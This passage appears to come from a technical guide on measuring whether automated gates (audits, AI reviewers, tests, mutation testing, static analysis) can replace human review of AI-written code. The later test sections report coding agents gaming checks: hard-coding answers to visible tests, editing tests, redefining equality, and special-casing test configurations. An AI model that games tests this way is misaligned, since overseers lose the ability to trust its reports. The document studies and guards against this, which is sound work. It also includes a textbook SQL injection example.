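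### How large an audit has to be

Six bad changes in 150 could easily have been three or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The Wilson interval is suitable for small percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.04), n is the number of changes audited (150) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.8% to 8.5%. Among 1,500 passed changes, that is 28 to 127 misses, so the gate's miss rate could be from about 17% to 48%. An audit of this size is enough to show that the gate catches some of what it should, but not to distinguish a fairly good gate from one that misses almost half.

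The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.9% to 7.1%. When the audit finds no misses, this interval has zero width and wrongly implies that the gate never misses.

When an audit of n changes finds no bad ones, the *rule of three* gives roughly 3/n as the highest plausible bad-pass rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no bad changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

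| Bad changes found | Audit needed to show a rate below 1% | Audit needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These sizes are minimums. A gate that passes bad changes at a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 audited changes without a bad one. A team that stops at 300 will therefore reject most gates of that quality. The team should instead set the larger sample size in advance, because adding changes until the figures look good makes the stated confidence too high. The same arithmetic applies to a report of zero reverts, such as Vercel's, though a revert is a weaker sign of a fault than an auditor's verdict.

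Each risk class needs its own audit sample, just as it does in the labelled set. Payments make up about 4% of the shop's changes, so a random audit of 300 would contain only about 12 of them. Even if all 12 were clean, the bad-pass rate for payments could still be as high as 22%. The 1% limit for the whole codebase is therefore almost no evidence about the class where a fault would do the most damage. At 40 payments changes a quarter, the shop would need nearly two years to collect the 300 required for a 1% limit on payments alone, even if it audited every one that the gate passed. A 0.1% limit would take almost 19 years. Random audits can't provide enough evidence about a small, dangerous class in any useful time. The shop can test the gate there with planted defects, but it should keep human review as well.

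All of these calculations assume that the audited changes are independent, but they often aren't. If an agent applies one template to 100 files and opens 100 changes, they will probably all be right or all wrong. Kwon's small, single-author study shows the effect. It ran several AI review pipelines three times each on eight pieces of code with planted defects. One pipeline that looked twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for one that looked once. If the runs were independent, that difference would have a p-value of 0.017, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But in 21 of 32 combinations of pipeline and case, the three runs all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the cut-off. A cautious team would count a batch of near-identical changes as one.

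### Several gates in a row

Most teams have more than one gate, and a bad change merges only if every gate passes it. For two gates:

combined miss rate = miss rate of the first × share of the first gate's misses that the second also misses

Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first let through, and 4% of bad changes merge. If the second misses 70% of what the first let through, 14% merge. Applied to the 200 bad changes in a labelled set, the second case looks like this:

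| | Second gate catches | Second gate misses |
|---|---|---|
| First gate catches | 148 | 12 |
| First gate misses | 12 | 28 |

Either gate alone lets 40 bad changes through. Together they let 28 through, but if their errors were independent, they would let only eight through. Some overlap is likely because some faults are hard for any checker to detect, and models may also share errors for reasons specific to models. Multiplying the separate miss rates therefore usually underestimates how many bad changes get through, and the error grows with each added gate. Three gates with independent 20% miss rates would let through 0.8% of bad changes, but a team should believe that figure only if it has measured it.

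To measure the overlap, the team runs every gate on every labelled change, including those that an earlier gate blocked. A live pipeline usually stops at the first failure, so its logs do not show what the later gates would have decided. For each gate, the team then counts the bad changes that no other gate stops. This count can reverse a ranking based on separate miss rates. Suppose a simple rule looks only for phone numbers in exports and catches 15 of the 200 bad changes, a miss rate of 92.5%. If all 15 are among the 40 that the first AI reviewer missed, the rule and that reviewer together miss 25, fewer than the two AI reviewers miss together.

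An *ablation* removes one check and recalculates the outcome. Maiorano did this for the chatbot's release gate, which had rejected two of 38 test runs. Without the check that answers cite evidence, the gate would have approved both. Removing the safety check would have changed no decisions. But the only severe failures in the comparison were the two that the full gate had rejected, so the ablation can't show what all the checks missed together. It also doesn't justify dropping the safety check, because the test runs may not have included the kind of failure that check is meant to catch. An ablation on a labelled set can show which labelled faults all the checks miss, though the set may still lack rare kinds of fault.

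Each added gate also blocks some acceptable changes. If two gates each block 10% of acceptable changes and their errors are independent, together they block 19%. A gate that catches nothing the others miss only adds to the number of acceptable changes blocked.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Many gates produce a score, and the team chooses the score at which the gate blocks. A stricter threshold turns some misses into catches and some correct passes into over-blocks. The choice depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary review.

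Suppose the shop tries three thresholds on its 2,000 labelled changes and sends every blocked change to a reviewer. The last four columns give the total cost, measured in reviews, if the harm from one miss equals the cost of 5, 10, 30 or 50 reviews.

| Threshold | Reviews | Misses | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 180 | 110 | 730 | 1,280 | 3,480 | 5,680 |
| Middle | 500 | 60 | 800 | 1,100 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
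| Strict | 1,080 | 20 | 1,180 | 1,280 | 1,680 | 2,080 |
| Review everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

For wording on help pages, where a miss might be as bad as having to do five more reviews, the lenient threshold is best. If a miss is as bad as ten reviews, the middle threshold is best, and at 30 the strict one is. At 50, no setting of this gate is worth using, and the shop should keep reviewing everything. Human review has no misses in the table only because reviewers' verdicts define a miss. Nobody knows precisely how bad a miss is, but the team often needs only a range. For example, the middle threshold is best whenever a miss is as bad as about 6.4 to 14.5 reviews.

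Some teams instead set the threshold by how many changes they want to qualify. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's automatic reviewer reached an approval rate of 60.31% after the company relaxed its risk-score threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. A percentile determines roughly how many changes qualify, but not how many of those a reviewer would have blocked, which has to be measured separately.

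However the team chooses a threshold, it should check that threshold on the held-back part of the labelled set. Some methods also allow for chance in the choice.

### Letting a model decide only when it is confident

An AI reviewer can use *selective evaluation*, giving a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passing the change to a person or a stronger model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which an unsure model first looks up more evidence. It also warns that a confidence threshold chosen by rule of thumb guarantees nothing about the errors among the verdicts the team accepts.

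Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure with such a guarantee. The team picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with humans, say 10%, and a tolerable chance that the procedure fails, also 10% in their experiments. It then goes through these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human verdicts, and record the model's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how often the model disagrees with the humans above it.
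3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold a little at a time, and stop before the upper limit exceeds 10%.

The third step can reject a threshold even when the observed disagreement rate meets the target. With eight disagreements in 100 confident verdicts, the observed rate of 8% meets the target, but the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold fails. With five disagreements, the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes.

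In the experiments, models chose the better of two summaries or two chatbot answers, and the thresholds were set using 500 human-labelled cases. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the procedure decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the threshold from the observed agreement rate alone, with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, met the target in 47.5% of splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the procedure decided 63.2% of cases and met the target 91.0% of the time.

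The model can decide more cases when its confidence tracks human agreement more closely. Jung and colleagues found that the models they tested were overconfident, whether confidence was measured by the probability a model assigned to its verdict or by asking the model directly. They got better estimates by prompting the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's verdicts, and measuring how much the answers agreed. The models then abstained on cases where people agreed less with one another.

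These were older models, but the guarantee has not proved dependable with newer ones either. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used more recent judges and a better confidence estimate, again with a target of 85% agreement. The method met the target in 94.8%, 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6% of runs on four datasets. Even when a theorem supports the chosen threshold, a team should test it on code changes that were not used to set it.

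A further problem for code review is that the guarantee covers only overall agreement. Reviewers accept 90% of the shop's changes, so a model that confidently passed everything would meet a 90% target with a miss rate of 100%. To get a useful guarantee, the shop would have to apply the procedure only to the model's "pass" verdicts, where the disagreement rate equals the bad-pass rate. For a 1% limit and the same 10% chance of failure, it would need at least 230 confident passes, none of which reviewers would block.

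*Conformal risk control* can limit the miss rate directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that a simple adjustment keeps the expected error on a new case below a chosen level. For a miss rate, the shop takes only the n changes that reviewers blocked and picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With 200 bad changes and a target of 10%, the shop can allow at most 19 misses. The strict threshold in the cost table narrowly fails, with 20 misses, exactly 10% of 200. The formula also sets a minimum amount of data, which for a 1% target is 99 bad changes, even if the gate catches all of them.

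This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit missed pixels in medical images to 10%, the average over 1,000 trials was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual trials must have exceeded 10%. Jung and colleagues' procedure gives a stricter guarantee because it limits the probability that a single calibration fails.

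The basic method also requires an error that never rises as the gate gets stricter. The miss rate meets that condition, but the bad-pass rate may not. If a gate passes 1,500 changes and 60 are bad, its bad-pass rate is 4%. If a stricter threshold passes 1,000 changes and 45 are bad, the number of misses falls but the bad-pass rate rises to 4.5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to errors that can rise as the gate gets stricter.

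Both procedures assume that future changes resemble those in the calibration set. More exactly, the old and new changes must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had all been shuffled together. A new coding model, a new kind of task or a rewritten part of the codebase can break that assumption. Turning the gate on can also break it. During a silent trial, the agent does not respond to the gate's results. Once the gate is on, the agent sees each rejection and revises the change until it passes, and some of those revisions may remove what triggered the rejection without fixing the fault.

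The evidence is mixed on how well thresholds hold up when the data change. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots, tested them on answers from another, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Kwon cites a 2026 result by Kotte in which a conformal method exceeded its error target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error limit loosens as the new data move away from the old, and that reweighting the old cases can restore it if the team knows how the mix has changed. A team that starts making twice as many payments changes could correct for that. If it replaces the model that writes the code, it probably won't know how the faults have changed and would need new labels.

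## Tests as a substitute for review

A team that stops reviewing code usually relies on its tests first, because it already has them and they block merges. To measure how well the tests replace a reviewer, the team can run them on its labelled set, using the version of the suite from when each change was first submitted. Authors often add a test after a reviewer complains, and including those later tests would credit the suite with catching faults that the reviewer found.

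### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

The most direct published comparison of tests with reviewers is METR's March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two colleagues. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A coding agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, plus regression tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior.

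Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They judged 296 patches written by five models; 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Nobody told the maintainers where a patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason for the request.

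The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. On average they rated those patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR uses the 68% to correct for how strict or inconsistent maintainers are. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues but maintainers would accept them on only 34%. METR divides each rate by the human patches' rate on the same measure (100% for tests, 68% for maintainers), which gives 60% and 50%. The raw gap of 26 percentage points becomes a normalised gap of 10.

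Across the five models, the raw gap averaged 34.9 points and the normalised gap 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, compared with 32% of the human patches. Normalising reduces the 60% to a little over 40%, which METR describes as "roughly half".

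The standard error understates the uncertainty in the correction. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers' strictness reduces approvals of AI-written and human patches by the same proportion, but even a lenient maintainer should reject a patch that doesn't fix the issue. The normalised gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so some of that variation may come from differences between maintainers rather than projects.

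Maintainers rejected test-passing patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue properly. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more passing patches with faults in core functionality. Claude 4 Opus had fewer test failures and more patches whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Better tests might have caught the functional faults but would have done little about working code that ignores the project's conventions.

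The set-up differed from normal review in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers had no continuous integration to run the project's tests and style checks automatically on each change, but they knew the patches had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

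### Evidence from 2026 models

No one appears to have repeated METR's study with newer models. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their own standards for merging into checklists. Some items are blockers, such as passing the tests or editing only permitted files. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score for the items they satisfy.

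One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where warnings go, the warning will be split between two places, a problem the maintainer had considered serious enough to block a merge.

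Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the harder edition in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions cleared every blocker, and up to 54.5% failed at least one. These results can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because a solution that fails an ordinary test also scores zero, no maintainer read the individual patches, and the tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated. They do suggest that the best models of late 2026 still often break rules that a maintainer would enforce.

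### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject valid patches. METR's maintainers looked at the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for one issue. That is 3.7% of issues, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 18%, and METR had not chosen these patches at random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many more faulty tests in the same benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, only one particular implementation could pass the tests. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task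 never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The two results differ partly because the groups examined different problems. Strong and weak agents alike fail tasks with faulty tests, so these tasks make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. OpenAI's percentage corresponds to 82 of the 138 problems. Suppose those 82 are the only tasks with faulty tests among the 500. If a weak agent also fails 250 sound tasks, faulty tests are involved in 25% of its 332 failures. If a strong agent also fails only 56 sound tasks, they are involved in 59% of its 138 failures.

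The groups also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the particular patch that failed. The answers can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may still be bad. The 82 problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of its tasks are flawed.

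OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of these broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The main problem was tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed weak tests that incomplete solutions passed.

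OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. A team's own suite is made up of such tests too. If the team investigates only the tests that agents keep failing, it will find many bad tests and overestimate how often its suite blocks good code. A random sample of blocked changes gives a fairer estimate. In everyday work, overly strict tests mainly waste time, because an agent that can read a test can usually meet its requirements, such as a specific function name. They become a safety problem if agents get used to editing tests that block their changes.

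### Measuring a test suite with mutation testing

The usual measure of a test suite is *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage does not show whether the tests would fail if the code gave a wrong result, because a test that calls a function without checking the result adds as much coverage as one that checks it. Inozemtseva and Holmes, in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to detect planted faults.

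*Mutation testing* plants those faults systematically. Suppose the online shop accepts returns within 30 days if the customer hasn't opened the product:

```python
def can_return(days, opened):
    return days <= 30 and not opened

def test_can_return():
    assert can_return(10, False) == True
    assert can_return(45, False) == False
```

The test covers every line. To find out what it would detect, a mutation tool does the following:

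1. It runs the tests on the original code to confirm that they pass.
2. It makes copies of the code, called *mutants*, each with one small alteration.
3. It runs the tests on every mutant.
4. It counts a mutant as *killed* if a test fails and as a *survivor* if all the tests pass.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `>` | Killed |
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed |
| The tool deletes `not` | Killed |
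| `<=` becomes `<` | Survives |
| `30` becomes `31` | Survives |
| The tool deletes `and not opened` | Survives |

The tests have full coverage but kill only 3 of the 6 mutants, a mutation score of 50%. The surviving mutants show that no test checks day 30, day 31 or an opened product. Adding those three cases kills all the mutants.

Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. If a function returns the larger of two numbers, replacing `>` with `>=` makes no difference, since either number is the right answer when they are equal. Someone has to identify these mutants and leave them out of the score.

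Running a full suite on thousands of mutants is slow, so a team might mutate only the lines a change touches. Google does this and shows surviving mutants to the author and the reviewer during code review (Petrović and Ivanković, *State of Mutation Testing at Google*, 2018). Without a reviewer, a team could require a minimum mutation score on the changed lines, though a coding agent might then write tests that confirm whatever its code does.

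A mutation score is useful only if mutants resemble real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). For 73% of the faults, tests that detected the real fault also detected mutants of common types. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to find more real faults, even when coverage was the same. But in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two when they compared suites of equal size. Some of the apparent benefit of a high score may therefore come from having more tests.

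A low mutation score on payment code is a good reason to keep reviewing that code, but a high score is weaker evidence for stopping, because a mutation tool can only alter code that exists. If the shop's export crashes for a customer with no orders because the agent wrote no code for that case, the omission doesn't lower the score.

### What project tests detect in updated dependencies

Many teams let tests alone approve *dependency updates*, which replace a library the program uses with a newer version. The change is often one version number, so a reviewer who reads only the diff learns little. The project's tests can catch a problem with the new version only if they exercise the library.

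Hejderup and Gousios, in *Can We Trust Tests to Automate Dependency Updates?* (2022), measured how well tests cover dependencies and catch faulty updates in well-tested Java projects. In 521 projects, tests exercised 58% of the calls to direct dependencies (libraries the project uses itself) and 21% of the calls to indirect dependencies (libraries that those libraries use). For 262 of the projects, the researchers created about 1.1 million artificial updates, each containing a simple fault in code that the project relied on. On average, the tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones.

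The tests missed 53% and 65% of the faults, in projects chosen because they had good tests. The share of test-approved updates that break something could still be small, because not every real update contains a fault. The faults were also mutants, not mistakes made by library authors. A team can repeat the measurement by planting faults in the libraries it uses before it lets updates merge unread. Hejderup and Gousios also built a tool that traces which parts of a project a changed library function can affect. It flagged 74% of the faults in direct dependencies and 64% of those in indirect ones.

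### Writing tests for one pending change

An existing test suite has no tests for faults that nobody anticipated. Engineers at Meta have tried to catch such faults by generating tests for each change before it merges. Most generated tests pass when they are created and protect against future mistakes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) instead describes tests that should pass on the old code and fail on the new code, revealing a fault that the change would introduce.

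A test of this kind also fails when a change in behaviour is intended. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, a test that expects a refusal on day 45 passes before the change and fails after it, although nothing is wrong. Meta's system therefore uses fixed rules and language models to identify which failures look like real faults. This cut the number of failures people had to examine by 70%.

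The study covered 22,126 generated tests. Methods that considered the content of the change flagged four times as many possible faults as ordinary protective tests. The researchers reported 41 possible faults to engineers, who confirmed eight as real faults that existing checks had not stopped. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. But as many as 33 of the 41 reports could have been false alarms, which would be a high rate for a gate, and the study does not report what share of faults the method misses. For now, these tests seem better suited to deciding which changes a person should review.

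### Tests that the coding agent wrote

When one agent writes both the code and its tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both. The test for phone numbers in the shop's export passed for this reason. Practitioners seem wary of such tests. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they were to accept a change without requesting further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For changes that add tests, 79.5% were willing if a human had written the change and 61.5% if an AI had.

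Many agent-written tests also check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 edits to test files from 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that signs of the test comparing a result with an expected one were weak or absent in 80.2% of the edits. The classification relies on patterns in the text, so it may overlook a comparison in a shared helper function or elsewhere in the same file. Even so, the finding shows why requiring a test file with every change is a poor gate.

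A simple way to check that a new test is related to the fix is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. FrontierCode applies this check to the agent's own tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* turns 65 of the company's merged changes into benchmark tasks, and accepts a task only if its tests fail without the real fix. Any team with a repository could build tasks the same way, then have reviewers read the solutions that pass. Snowflake's best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries, but the company did not have reviewers read the solutions, so nobody knows how many its engineers would have merged.

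The tests that accompany merged agent-written changes often pass even without the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems and found that 17 of 28 merged fixes came with tests that also passed on the unfixed code. A test of whether the program still gives the right answers can reasonably pass before and after a speed improvement, but it doesn't show that the program got faster. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised gain and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

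### Tests that the coding agent can see

Even good tests become weaker evidence when an agent can read them and keep revising its code until they pass. To measure how much weaker, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification, visible tests and hidden tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query.

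Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points. The largest gaps tended to occur in the largest programs. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and all the tasks required building a system from scratch, so results may differ for small changes to an existing codebase.

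The most flagrant case was a C compiler written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex worked out the correct output for each visible test in advance and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the fake one scored higher on the visible tests.

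Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", though much of it is unfinished work that the visible tests missed. For a team deciding what to merge, unfinished work and cheating pose a similar risk.

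Showing agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to nine on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates cheating by altering tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass their tests. According to *Truthgate* (2026), leading models often passed anyway. Some edited the tests or added code for the specific test inputs. Others redefined the comparison operator so that equality checks always succeeded. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents a subtler case in Carbon, a date-handling library. The agent noticed that the visible tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and added a branch for that configuration.

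Making the tests read-only stops an agent from editing them, and in ImpossibleBench this did not hurt performance on legitimate tasks. Agents could still special-case specific inputs or redefine comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the legitimate tasks, presumably because they could no longer learn from failures. A team can give the agent a read-only set of tests to use while it works, and use a hidden set to decide whether the change merges.

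### Scenarios kept hidden from the agent

In February 2026, StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, described its "software factory", in which people neither write nor review code. The team found that agents could pass narrow tests with trivial code, such as a function that always returns "true". It therefore writes *scenarios* that describe what users should be able to do, and stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them.

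A scenario follows a user's task from start to finish. In a scenario for the shop, a support worker might export the history of a customer with no orders and receive a file with headings but no rows. StrongDM runs its scenarios against imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, which it built to test thousands of cases without affecting the real ones. Since a scenario can have many acceptable outcomes, a language model judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The model's judgments can be wrong, so it needs calibrating like any other gate.

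StrongDM's account explains the method but gives no miss rate and no comparison with human reviewers. The evidence for hidden scenarios is indirect. ImpossibleBench shows that hiding tests removes most opportunities to cheat, and SpecBench shows that hidden tests can expose failures that visible ones miss.

Hidden scenarios also become less reliable with repeated use. Each failure gives the agent some information about the scenario, and after enough attempts it can fit its code to scenarios it has never read. The team can slow this down by reporting only the general behaviour that failed, adding new scenarios regularly, and keeping a few for a single final run. If a change fails that run, a person should look at it, because sending it back for another attempt would let the agent use the final scenarios as feedback too.

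Hiding the tests from an agent does not make them cover requirements that nobody wrote down. The agents in METR's study never saw the tests, and maintainers still rejected more than half of the patches that passed.

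## Static analysis and formal proof as substitutes for review

A test shows what code does with the inputs somebody chose. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can flag a fault that no test triggers. A formal proof covers every possible input. Either method can block a merge, but only for faults that someone has described in advance in a rule or specification.

### How four tools judge one function

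Suppose the shop's agent writes this function to fetch a customer's orders:

```python
import json
from sqlite3 import Connection
from flask import Request

def export_orders(request: Request, db: Connection) -> str:
    email = request.args["email"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function has an SQL injection vulnerability because it pastes the email address from a web request directly into a database query. Anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address gets every customer's orders.

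| Tool | How it reaches a verdict | What it flags here |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | Matches known patterns in the code | The unused `json` import |
| Type checker | Works out what kind of value each expression produces and compares it with what the code declares | The function declares text but returns a list |
| Data-flow scanner | Follows values from untrusted sources to dangerous operations | The email address reaches a database query |
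| Dependency scanner | Looks up the project's libraries and versions in a database of known vulnerabilities | Nothing in the function, but possibly an old version of Flask, the web library it imports |

The type checker passes the injection because joining two pieces of text is legal. A linter rule against queries built by joining text would catch this fault, but it would also flag a harmless query joined from two fixed pieces. Secure Code Warrior, a security-training company, explains that some tools search the text of the code directly, while others first parse it into a syntax tree. Parsing at least lets a tool ignore a query that appears only in a comment.

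The data-flow scanner is more selective. It marks `email` as untrusted because it comes from a request, marks `query` because it contains `email`, and warns when `query` reaches `execute`. It needs lists of untrusted sources, dangerous operations, and functions that make a value safe. The scanner misses the same injection if the shop uses a database library that isn't on the list of dangerous operations, and it may flag safe code if the shop has its own function for checking addresses.

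Once the agent has fixed everything the four tools flag, `SELECT *` still exports every column, including the phone numbers.

### How often warnings match reviewers' comments

Singh, Sekar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort*, ran PMD, a static analyser for Java, on 92 pull requests from 23 popular projects. Two of the researchers compared its warnings with 274 review comments and counted a match when both identified the same problem on the same lines, or proposed the same solution. PMD matched 43 comments, or 15.7%. It gave no warning for nearly all the others. The researchers proposed four new rules, including ones for indentation and commented-out code, that would have matched almost 17% more.

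Only those 43 of PMD's 735 warnings matched a comment. The other 94% weren't necessarily wrong, since a reviewer may overlook a problem or not think it worth mentioning. But a team that blocked merges on every PMD warning would have stopped many changes over things its reviewers had let pass.

Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven Java projects to find how many a tool could detect without any false alarms or misses. Existing tools could detect 22%, and simple new rules could detect another 16%. This 38% included all 61 concerns about the code's appearance, but only two of the 59 about logic and none of the 31 about design. The most common concern was a stray space at the end of a line, which few reviewers would block a merge over, so such tools could probably replace less than 38% of *blocking*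 objections.

Reviewers' actions are consistent with their comments. In *Would static analysis tools help developers with code reviews?*, Panichella, Arnaoudova and colleagues (2015) tracked warnings through successive versions of changes in six open-source Java projects. The overall density of warnings barely changed during review, but in a few categories, such as import statements and regular expressions, developers often removed more than half of the warnings, and sometimes all of them. Panichella and colleagues recommend enforcing those categories before review and warn that enforcing all categories would produce far too many false alarms.

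### Security scanners on changes that proved vulnerable

Reviewers' comments can't show how well a tool finds faults that reviewers miss. None of the 417 concerns that Gunawardena and colleagues studied was about security. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested five free scanners on 815 commits (recorded edits) that had contributed to 319 publicly reported vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects.

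The best scanner, Flawfinder, gave a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the commits. At least one of the five scanners did so for 541 of the 697 commits in which the researchers could locate such a function, or 78%.

These detection rates are generous because they count any warning in the vulnerable function as a detection. When the warning also had to match the broad type of weakness, Flawfinder's rate fell to 38%, and CodeQL's fell from 46% to 11%. The researchers read 400 of the warnings in vulnerable functions and found that 7% were relevant to the vulnerability, 76% were irrelevant, and the rest had either the right line or the right problem but not both. A gate that blocked on these warnings would often stop a vulnerable change for the wrong reason, and the vulnerability could remain after the agent's repair.

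The study contains no clean changes, so it doesn't give an over-block rate. The warnings are still somewhat useful for deciding what to review first. Reviewers who read the changed functions in order of CodeQL warning density would get through 13% less code before reaching the first vulnerable one. Speed also matters for a gate, and the average run time ranged from 20 seconds to 45 minutes, depending on the tool.

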